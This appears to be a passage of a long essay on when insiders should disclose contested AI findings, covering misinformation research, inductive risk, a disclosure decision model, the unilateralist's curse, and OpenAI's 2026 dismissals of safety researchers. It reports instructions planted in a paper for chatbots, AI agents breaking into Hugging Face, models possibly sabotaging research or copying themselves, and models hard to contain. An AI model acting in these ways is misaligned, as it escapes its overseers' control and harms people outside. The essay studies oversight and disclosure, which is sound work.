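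False claims also seem to have only a small effect, on average, after they are corrected. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with more than 6,500 participants. Corrections did not fully remove the effect of false information, but the remaining correlation was only 0.05 in size, where 0 would mean no remaining effect. Corrections worked better when they came from whoever had spread the false claim, and worse when the original source was credible, when people had heard the claim repeatedly, or when the correction came late.

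Given those findings, the Toner-Rodgers paper should be unusually hard to correct. It came from MIT and had the approval of famous economists. Newspapers and official bodies repeated its claims, and the correction took six months. MIT told Toner-Rodgers to ask the preprint server to withdraw the paper, because it understood that the server accepted such requests only from authors. When he didn't, MIT wrote to the server itself.

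Chatbots can also keep false claims in circulation. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that some chatbots draw on retracted research when they answer questions. A user may therefore get the original claim without the correction.

People may also remember a stronger claim than the one the researcher made. Within months of Kosmyna's preprint, a psychologist complained in Pirate Wires' *ChatGPT Doesn't Cause Brain Damage* (2025) that many reporters had wrongly said the preprint proved that ChatGPT damages people's brains. CNN, CBS News, The New Yorker and many others had covered the study, according to MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*.

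Kosmyna expected people to use chatbots to summarise the paper, so she planted instructions for them in it, such as to read only one table. Several people did post AI summaries online. The instructions drew attention to careless reading, but anyone relying on those summaries would also learn less about a study that was already easy to misunderstand.

### Whether people believe the next warning

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed these problems, and many are very hard. Nusca (2025) explains in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil had misunderstood the website he was relying on. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs it, replied that listing a problem as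 "open" meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed.

Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Demis Hassabis, who runs rival Google DeepMind, called the affair "embarrassing". Unlike Kosmyna, Weil had no pending decision to influence, so OpenAI would have lost very little by asking Bloom first.

The episode seems to have made people more suspicious of OpenAI's next big mathematical claim. In May 2026 the company announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1946, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Claims General-Purpose AI Solved an 80-Year Mathematical Problem* noted that this announcement met heavier scrutiny than the earlier one. According to a report quoted on Slashdot, OpenAI published supporting remarks from mathematicians, including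 Bloom, alongside the result. If OpenAI lost some credibility through the earlier mistake, it responded by bringing better evidence the next time. That is a fairly healthy outcome, but OpenAI had the money and contacts to achieve it. An insider who has been publicly wrong once may find that no expert wants to look at the next claim.

Research is mixed on whether false alarms make the public ignore later warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had people decide whether to salt a town's roads overnight, with a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them, and the researchers varied how often it recommended salt on nights that turned out not to freeze. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no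 significant difference to whether people followed the advice. People followed the advice more and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

The evidence from real tornado warnings is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher recent rate of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Simmons and Sutter's study has the advantage of measuring casualties, but other differences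 between areas could explain some of what they found.

Applying this to AI takes some guesswork. A weather service issues the same kind of warning many times, and people can see whether a tornado arrives. Warnings about AI come from many people and concern different things, and we may never find out whether a claim about sentience was right. Lemoine probably damaged his own credibility with many AI researchers. It is much less clear that he made the public doubt other people's warnings, such as one about a model helping with cyberattacks.

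### Attention, and the subject of AI consciousness

Weil's mistake also distracted people from GPT-5's useful work in finding relevant papers. The Decoder pointed out that this is valuable when papers are scattered or use inconsistent terminology, and the mathematician Terence Tao thinks that speeding up such work is the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Bloom agreed that the model's literature searching was impressive and saw "no need to describe it as something it's not". An accurate announcement would probably have received less attention, but its readers would have learned what the model could do.

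A larger worry about the LaMDA affair is that Lemoine made AI consciousness harder to discuss seriously. In the New York Times article *If A.I. Systems Become Conscious, Should They Have Rights?*, Kevin Roose (2025) wrote that the subject was taboo among serious AI researchers, who feared looking like cranks, and that everyone remembered Lemoine's dismissal. This is a reporter's plausible impression, but he did not measure whether researchers became less willing to discuss the subject after June 2022, and they may well have avoided it before. If people did become more nervous, Google's decision to fire Lemoine may also have been a cause, and a company can fire someone even when their claim is correct.

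Lemoine's claim did not prevent later research on AI consciousness, and it may have encouraged some of it. In a November 2022 talk, published as *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers began with the claim and Google's reply that there was plenty of evidence against it. He said this had made him curious about what the evidence on each side might be. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Butlin, Long and colleagues, assessed existing systems against several scientific theories of consciousness, though this work might have been done without him.

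Some other concerns about LaMDA still made the news alongside Lemoine's claim. Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy* used the story to tell readers about problems it considered more pressing, including bias, hateful language and misinformation. It also reminded them that two leaders of Google's Ethical AI team said the company had forced them out in 2020 after they identified bias in its language models. The article shows that a weak claim can draw readers to better-supported ones, though one article cannot show what the rest of the press would have covered if Lemoine had stayed quiet.

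Claims like Lemoine's were likely to recur. According to Mollman, an interviewer asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in 2023 whether he worried about such beliefs spreading, and he answered that "you will see more like this". An agreed way of talking about these claims would therefore help.

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, propose five principles for organisations whose work might create conscious AI or help people understand it. One, on communication, is that organisations should not make overconfident or misleading statements about their ability to understand or create conscious AI. They should also acknowledge how uncertain the subject is, consider how their statements could affect public opinion and policy, and keep in mind the aim of not mistreating AI systems that might matter morally.

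Lemoine met this standard better in his cautious April report than in his June email. Google's spokesman also fell short of it when he said there was evidence against sentience but gave none.

In another principle, Butlin and Lappas advise organisations to share information with the public, other researchers and the authorities, except where this would help irresponsible people build conscious systems that might suffer or cause harm. The advice is voluntary and meant for organisations, so it gives little help to an employee whose company won't share anything. Newspaper headlines may also overstate a carefully worded claim, as Kosmyna found. But careful wording takes almost no effort, and it leaves a record that people can check the headline against.

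### Criticism in the open

Waiting for peer review may not help much, because it is slow and reviewers miss things. *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, whose writer has a background in materials science, argues that the Toner-Rodgers paper would probably have passed peer review if it had not attracted so much attention. The paper was under consideration at the Quarterly Journal of Economics, and Toner-Rodgers's website said the journal had asked him to revise and resubmit it. The most suspicious parts concerned materials, which reviewers at an economics journal might not have understood. For example, he claimed to have compared the atomic structures of very different kinds of material on a single scale, which would be extremely difficult even for a specialist.

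The paper's early release helped expose it. A preprint reached Elkan, who was neither an economist nor one of the journal's reviewers, and he asked why no company was boasting about such a tool. The blog's writer thinks a public comment section beside the preprint would have ended the matter sooner, because a materials scientist who saw the problems could have told the economists discussing the paper.

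Open criticism can itself be verification, and it can be quick. Bloom corrected Weil within days. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* describes a 2023 preprint in which researchers claimed to have made a room-temperature superconductor. Other groups tried to reproduce it, and within a couple of weeks new preprints appeared to have debunked it. The article acknowledges that this effort was arguably a waste that review before publication could have prevented.

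But critics choose what to read, and the article suggests that the vast majority of preprints probably get no meaningful scrutiny. A researcher who publishes early and hears no objections cannot assume anyone has checked the work. Famous claims attract critics, but many people have heard the claims by then. The detailed critique of *Your Brain on ChatGPT* came about seven months after the preprint, close to the eight months or more that Kosmyna had not wanted to wait for peer review.

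Critics also need something to examine. Bloom could look up the papers GPT-5 had found, and laboratories could try to make the superconductor themselves. Outsiders could see that the results in the Toner-Rodgers paper looked odd, but they could not inspect the data or ask the unnamed company whether the trial had taken place. Lemoine's critics outside Google had much the same problem.

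## How certain should someone be before speaking?

Someone deciding whether to publish a contested finding can err by announcing something false or by keeping quiet about something true. Requiring more evidence makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, so how much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. Philosophers of science call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*.

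Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. He thought this was partly an ethical decision. We would want to be very sure that a drug did not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people, but we could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves this.

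Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that such decisions come up throughout a study, not only when a scientist draws the conclusion. Her main example is a 1978 experiment in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven of them could not agree and decided by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will probably miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin, while one who calls them all malignant may cause industry to pay for unnecessary rules.

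OpenAI made a similar judgement when it treated its testers' doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update as harmless.

Douglas also explains that testing is attractive because a better test can reduce both false positives and false negatives. With any given test, a researcher can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Using more animals can improve a test, but a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million. Verifying a claim about AI can also reduce both kinds of error, but it takes time, and the decision that the claim bears on may have to be made before verification is finished.

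### Stating the uncertainty instead

Rudner argued that speakers must still decide how much evidence is enough, even if they only say how sure they are and let other people decide what to do. In his view, a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has a certain probability has accepted another hypothesis, that this probability is correct, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough.

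Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replied that scientists can keep weakening a claim until hardly any doubt about it remains. They can say that something is possible, that they have not been able to rule it out, or that it follows if one accepts a particular error rate. His model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. The guidance lists six levels of understanding, from a process scientists barely understand to one for which they can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each. Betz favors this approach because he thinks elected decision-makers, not a handful of experts, should choose how much risk a society takes.

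Betz quotes an objection from a later book by Douglas that somebody still has to judge whether an estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this depends on how much an error would matter. Betz answers that a sufficiently cautious statement is as secure as the statement that coal burns, which no policymaker worries about. Betz's logic seems right. When Lemoine wrote in his April report that nobody could yet say definitively whether LaMDA was sentient, he ran almost no risk of being wrong.

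But people may miss careful wording. In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, Stephen John (2014) argues that people are likely to hear "extremely likely" as "true" and "unclear" as "false", and that speakers are partly responsible for misunderstandings they could have foreseen. Kosmyna's experience with headlines about brain damage suggests he has a point.

A hedge also leaves open whether to speak. An AI researcher could truthfully say that hundreds of alarming things are possible, and would have to choose which to take to a newspaper. That choice depends on how likely and how serious they are, so deciding what to publicise still requires the ethical judgement that Betz wanted to remove from the finding. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they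 have practical reasons to make such judgements.

### A high bar for public claims

John proposes that the standard of evidence should depend on who is listening. He discusses research on whether neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, harm wild bees. An unnecessary ban could seriously damage farming, but he thinks a collapse in bee populations would arguably be worse. A scientist advising one regulator knows roughly what that regulator stands to lose from each mistake, so can adjust the standard of evidence accordingly.

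Someone who publishes cannot do this, because anyone may read the claim, now or years later, and readers have different things at stake. John therefore thinks scientists should hold their public claims to a fixed, high standard. If they assert only what is extremely likely to be true, nearly everyone can rely on what they say without investigating how cautious each scientist was. But a high standard does not guarantee agreement. British and European scientists both demanded strong evidence about neonicotinoids but drew different conclusions from the same studies.

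The disadvantage of a high standard is that people may misread scientists' silence when the evidence falls short of it. In 2013 Lord de Mauley, a British environment minister, explained his government's vote against a European ban by saying that "our scientific evidence doesn't support it". John thinks de Mauley may have confused evidence too weak to prove harm with evidence too weak to justify action. He therefore argues that scientists also have a duty to "speak out" when the evidence is good enough for some people to act on, even if it doesn't meet the standard for a public scientific claim. He admits that this is awkward, because people may give such statements the authority that only claims meeting the high standard have earned.

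A contested finding falls below John's high standard almost by definition, so on his view nobody should announce one as established. That counts against the claim "LaMDA is sentient", but much less against the April report, which Lemoine wrote for a few executives who could have ordered more research. John had scientific journals in mind, and no reviewers enforce a standard when an insider talks to a reporter. But readers still give some authority to a "Google engineer", so the worry about borrowing authority applies to insiders too.

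### A simple model

According to Douglas, the philosopher Carl Hempel, who introduced the term inductive risk, argued that a rule for accepting hypotheses makes sense only once somebody has put a value on each possible outcome. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how to do this for disclosure.

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *B* the benefit of disclosing it in time if it is true, and *C* the cost of disclosing it if it is false. Silence counts as zero. Speaking now is then worth

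pB − (1 − p)C.

If the only alternative is silence, it makes sense to speak when this is above zero, which happens when

p > C / (B + C).

If a true claim would do 100 units of good and a false one would do 10 units of harm, the threshold is about 9%. It rises to 50% when the harm equals the good, and to 90% when the harm is nine times the good. Someone can therefore be right to disclose a claim they think is probably false, just as people report a smell of gas even when they think a leak is unlikely. John's high standard makes sense if a public audience always includes someone for whom C, the harm from a false claim, is large.

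Silence is rarely the only alternative, though, because the person can usually try to have the claim tested first. Suppose testing takes *T* months and has a probability *s* of confirming the claim if it is true. To keep things simple, suppose it never confirms a false claim, so that someone who waits for confirmation never has to pay C. The danger is that the decision closes in the meantime. If it closes at a monthly rate *λ*, the chance that it is still open after T months is e^(−λT), and waiting is worth

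p · s · B · e^(−λT).

Suppose an insider thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true and would need six months to test it. B is 100, and C is either 10 or 20.

| Monthly rate at which the decision closes (λ) | Chance that testing confirms a true claim (s) | Value of waiting | Value of speaking now if C = 10 | Value of speaking now if C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 14.8 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 11.0 | 12 | 4 |
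| 0.05 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 12 | 4 |

When C is 10, waiting is better only if the decision closes slowly and the test is reliable. Speaking now is slightly better if the decision closes twice as fast, and much better if the test misses half of all true claims. When C is 20, waiting is better in every case.

The possibility of testing also raises the threshold for speaking. Someone who could have waited gains only the part of the benefit that delay would have lost, so speaking now beats waiting when

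p > C / (C + B(1 − s·e^(−λT))).

With C at 10, this gives thresholds of about 28%, 18% and 14% for the three rows of the table, compared with 9% when the alternative was silence. An insider who is 20% sure meets the second and third. With C at 20, the thresholds rise to about 44%, 31% and 24%, and the same insider meets none of them.

The same equation shows how long it is worth waiting for a test. With a fully reliable test and C at 10, the insider should wait up to about ten months if the decision has a 5% chance of closing each month, and up to about five months if that chance is 10%.

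Weil had no reason to hurry his claim about the Erdős problems, because λ was close to zero. Kosmyna assumed λ was high for her study of ChatGPT but had little evidence that it was.

Lemoine's claim about sentience is unusual because it had no accepted test, so s was close to zero and waiting for confirmation was worth almost nothing. That removes the argument for waiting, but p still had to be above the lower threshold, C/(B + C), and his edited conversations gave other people little reason to think it was. His narrower claim about how LaMDA differed from GPT-3 had a much higher s, at least inside Google.

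### What the model leaves out

Waiting lets an insider decide later whether to make a disclosure that can't be undone. The model leaves out this flexibility, so it makes waiting look worse than it is. For example, an insider who learns in the second month that the company has moved the launch forward can speak then, without waiting for the test to finish.

The insider can also speak after a test fails to confirm the claim. In the table's last row, the test misses half of all true claims, so a failure would lower the insider's estimate from 20% to about 11%. That is still above the 9% threshold for C = 10, so speaking would be worthwhile if the decision were still open. Including this option raises the value of waiting from 7.4 to 8.9, which is still less than the 12 for speaking immediately.

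B may be much smaller than the speaker hopes. It falls if outsiders cannot check the information or act on it, and some of it disappears after deployment, when certain decisions become hard to reopen. If B is 50 instead of 100 in the table's second row, speaking now is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5, so waiting becomes the better choice. People are also more likely to act on a claim that has been confirmed, but the model assigns the same benefit to confirmed and unconfirmed claims.

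C is uncertain too. Studies of corrections and false alarms suggest that the lasting damage from a false claim is often modest, but hardly any of them concern AI. The model leaves out the consequences for the speaker, who may lose a job whether the claim is true or false. It also leaves out wording, although a careful warning probably has a lower C than a confident announcement, and perhaps a lower B because it gets less attention.

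B and C also depend on whose values are used to set them. An insider who fears powerful AI will set B high, and a shareholder may prefer a high C. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, uses the term "epistemic risk misalignment" for cases where scientists decide how much risk of error to accept using values their audience does not share. Stating the values along with the claim would at least let people disagree.

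The formula's most serious weakness is probably that the speaker has to estimate p, the probability that the claim is true. Someone convinced by a conversation with a chatbot will put in something close to 100%, and the formula will then favor speaking almost regardless of the downsides, so it cannot correct overconfidence. It is more useful for working out how likely a claim would have to be to justify speaking. The speaker can then ask someone less involved whether the claim is that likely.

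### When many people could speak

Several people often know about the same finding, and any of them could disclose it. Suppose that disclosure would do more harm than good, and that 20 insiders each have a 5% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If they judge independently, the chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance that at least one of them discloses it.

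*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and pay too much. Nobody in the model is selfish or especially careless, but the most optimistic person acts for everyone. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few imported rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

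To bring the group's risk back down to 5%, each of the 20 insiders would need an error rate of about one in 400. People can't just decide to be that accurate, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest other remedies. The insiders can share their evidence before anyone acts. Each can also imagine being the most optimistic person in the group and lower their estimate accordingly. In one version of the paper's model, a person acting alone should go ahead if a disclosure seems to do any good, but with four people each should act only if the apparent good exceeds the typical size of their errors. A group can also vote, or each member can guess how a vote would go and follow that result while still disagreeing in private.

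Holding a vote requires deciding who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues mention that the voters could include everyone the decision affects, not only those able to carry it out. For an AI system, this might mean millions of people, and they could not vote on whether to disclose a finding without learning what it is.

Lemoine had some reason to be less confident, since few colleagues seemed to share his view and none answered his email. But silence is poor evidence of what people think, since some may have agreed with him and worried about their jobs, and others may not have opened the email.

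The 64% figure also depends on the insiders making independent mistakes. If all 20 read the same memo and reason about it the same way, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful disclosure falls towards 5%. Their agreement then also provides little more evidence than one person's judgement.

### When too few people speak

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their view. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among those people. The paper suggests that a vote that included outsiders might have supported him. It also concedes that advice to conform would make things worse where people already hesitate too much to act alone.

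The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people normally conform and stay loyal to their friends, and that institutions punish dissenters with anything from lawsuits to missed promotions. The post offers historical examples but no data on how many useful disclosures these pressures prevent.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fear of dismissal stops 19 out of every 20 insiders who would otherwise speak. The chance that someone in the group of 20 makes the harmful disclosure then falls from 64% to about 5%. But if a disclosure would do good, and each insider has a 60% chance of recognising this, the same fear lowers the chance that anyone speaks from near certainty to about 46%. Retaliation is therefore a crude remedy for the curse, because it discourages good disclosures as well as bad ones.

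Shared incentives may be worse, because they affect what people believe as well as what they dare to do. A commenter on the post observed that the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good, whereas most people who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers were involved in what the papers revealed. Employees who built an AI system, or own shares in the company selling it, have a common reason to find a worrying result unconvincing. Their mistakes then tend towards silence, so adding more of them to the group does little to help.

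The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. If five managers must all approve a disclosure that would do good, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one will block it 41% of the time. An insider may therefore face both problems, with too many people inside the company who can block disclosure and too many outside it who could leak the finding.

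Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. His example is a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later stages of development exist to catch dangerous drugs. By the same reasoning, an insider needs less certainty to tell someone who will test a claim than to tell a newspaper, which may publish it before anyone has tested it.

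Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he considered future AI to be all three. This calls for caution from insiders, but he thinks large technology companies should not rely on their own first judgement either. Such a company can release a harmful product to many people at once, and regulators may struggle to remove it if it is popular. When several companies could release similar systems, the one that most underestimates the danger may well go first, and an insider who keeps quiet out of modesty could be deferring to that company.

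## How does company secrecy about unreleased systems change the choice?

Waiting for verification makes sense only if somebody will verify the claim. Outsiders cannot run a system that a company has not released, and most of the people who can run it are employees who have signed confidentiality agreements. The company decides whether to test the claim, who runs the test and whether to share the result. An insider who waits for verification may therefore be relying on the company to judge a claim about its own system.

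In the simple model's first example, waiting for a test was worth slightly more than speaking at once (14.8 against 12), assuming the public would hear if the claim was confirmed. If the chance that the company would run the test and publish an embarrassing result is below about 81%, speaking at once is better.

A company's reassurance is also weaker evidence than an independent test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that outsiders give an alarming claim a 20% chance of being true. If the claim is false, there is a 95% chance the company will announce that it found nothing wrong. If the claim is true, there is still a 60% chance of that announcement, because tests miss things and managers can keep bad results private. The announcement should then lower the outsiders' estimate only to about 14%. If an independent tester would miss a real problem only 10% of the time, the same announcement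 from that tester should lower the estimate to under 3%.

### How little outsiders learn

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors* for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The report acknowledges a "significant information gap" about how companies use their own systems internally. It quotes the International AI Safety Report, by 96 experts: "Very little is publicly known about internal deployments."

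Companies may become more secretive about their AI systems. AI researchers are scarce and valuable, so a company whose system can do some of their work may gain more by keeping it from competitors than by selling it. Some of the most capable systems might then be used only inside the company and never released. This prediction is based on incentives and has little data behind it. If it is right, anyone who waits for outsiders to test a released system before disclosing a finding could wait forever.

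Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies use internal systems with little scrutiny and incomplete safeguards, but said there was no public evidence either way. A secretive company may be careful, but it can get credit for that only from people willing to take its word.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* in January 2025. The paper explains why people outside a company might have a right to know more about its unreleased systems. METR says safety testing before release makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a powerful AI model could harm others while still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself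 to other computers.

METR argues that a company developing such a model in secret puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent and denies them the chance to prepare. METR's example is an image generator that can make photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know it exists may be fooled by pictures online that they could otherwise have treated with suspicion.

METR concludes that the public deserves to know what a company is doing to reduce the risks, and that independent experts should scrutinise those measures. METR does such reviews itself, so it is not a neutral judge of how much scrutiny companies need. But its argument doesn't depend on any particular model being dangerous. A contested finding about an internal system can matter to people who will never use that system.

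### Good reasons for secrecy

METR also accepts that companies should keep some things private. One reason is security, since thieves are less likely to try to steal a model if they don't know that it exists or what it can do. Another is the risk of misuse. METR compares a dangerous AI capability to a software flaw the developer doesn't yet know about. Responsible researchers don't announce such a flaw as soon as they find it, because criminals would use it before anyone could fix it.

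Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A new training method may have been expensive to develop, and a detailed safety report could show competitors how it works. To address this concern, Stix and colleagues recommended *targeted transparency*, in which a company gives critical safety information only to selected people, such as cleared staff and government agencies.

The work on an unreleased system may also be unfinished. Developers keep changing a model during training, so an alarming result from one version may disappear in the next. It may also come from a broken test. A company that announced every such result would raise many false alarms, and outsiders would have no good way to tell which results mattered.

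Security and trade secrecy are good reasons to withhold particular facts. If a model escapes from a test environment, security may justify withholding how it escaped, but is a much weaker reason to hide that it escaped at all. Trade secrecy is harder for outsiders to assess, because almost anything about a model could help a competitor. A result that embarrasses the company will often be commercially sensitive too, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company withheld it to protect trade secrets or to avoid embarrassment.

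### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An insider who doubts the company's conclusion could ask independent testers for help. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team in a dispute involving contact with such testers.

According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI had asked METR to independently audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Balesni had earlier been at Apollo Research, where he worked on *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

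When the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It repeated the accusation in a 9 October statement, printed in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, or disclose the specific reasons for them.

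The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they made public on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They said the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work. Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time.

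Korbak said on social media that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR as a reason, but only verbally. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable by humans. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by supporters of whistleblowers, OpenAI told Balesni it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations.

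Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not removed the access when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and said she reported it to the executive within minutes.

The most specific allegation comes from press reports. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research organisation Redwood Research. An employer might reasonably worry about disappearing messages to an outsider, but many people use the setting routinely, and it doesn't show what the researchers wrote. If the messages are gone, neither side can use them to settle the question.

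According to Constantin, the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Their letter more cautiously describes what they believed their jobs allowed. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had approved what Korbak told METR. The rules may also have been unclear, and OpenAI may now read them more strictly than its staff did. OpenAI may have privacy or legal reasons for saying so little, but without more information, outsiders cannot judge whether it punished people for misconduct or for becoming too close to its examiners.

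Employees may have a similar problem. The researchers asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers no longer work there and have an interest in saying this, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. But the warning is plausible, because an employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal can only be sure of avoiding the same outcome by having fewer conversations.

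The researchers did not support all early disclosure. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had reported concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. The three denied being the source and wrote that the article had "undermined our own work" on limits across the industry. They did not explain how, but companies may become less willing to negotiate in private once the subject is in the news. The three shared the concern but had wanted it kept out of the press. The model should therefore consider the harm early disclosure can do even when the claim is true, because a leak may disrupt existing efforts to address the problem.

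### The House letter

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman at OpenAI. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the company's pause on its most capable models in place until it had independent oversight. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. The lawmakers wanted answers to their 11 sets of questions by 13 November. OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply.

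In the letter, the lawmakers also raised an earlier failure to pass on information. According to Constantin, they cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. In August, Casar had already asked OpenAI about security incidents, but the company's reply on 31 August did not mention these warnings.

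If the report is right, it is good evidence against relying on a company to volunteer what its staff have told it. The employees raised their concern internally, as most people would advise. A congressman then asked the company about its security failures and still didn't hear about the employees' concern. He had no way of knowing the warnings existed, so he could hardly have asked about them.

On the day of the House letter, OpenAI announced that in a replay of the Hugging Face breach, new monitoring tools had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened and may have designed the tools with the breach in mind. A better test would use incidents that someone else chose and the designers had never seen.

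### What outside assessors may publish

OpenAI continued to work with outside testers, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can talk to OpenAI's researchers and receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. METR will examine alignment (whether models do as they should) and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models through trial and error.

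*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes an arrangement with Apollo in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. This is far more than an outsider could do alone, but OpenAI keeps some control over what the public hears. It may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

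The terms are stricter about what employees tell the assessors. Apollo cannot publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, and a careful tester would want more than one person's word anyway. But employees' memories may be the only evidence of some things, such as a manager's decision not to run a test. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers at least know something is missing.

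The blogger welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access. An OpenAI insider who doubts the company's account of a model now has a better option than telling a manager. OpenAI still partly controls whether the public learns the answer.

### Two dozen sources and no test data

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen anonymous sources who knew about internal debates at the two companies. The sources said that unreleased models were far more powerful than anything available to the public and had become difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believed the models could be released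 safely.

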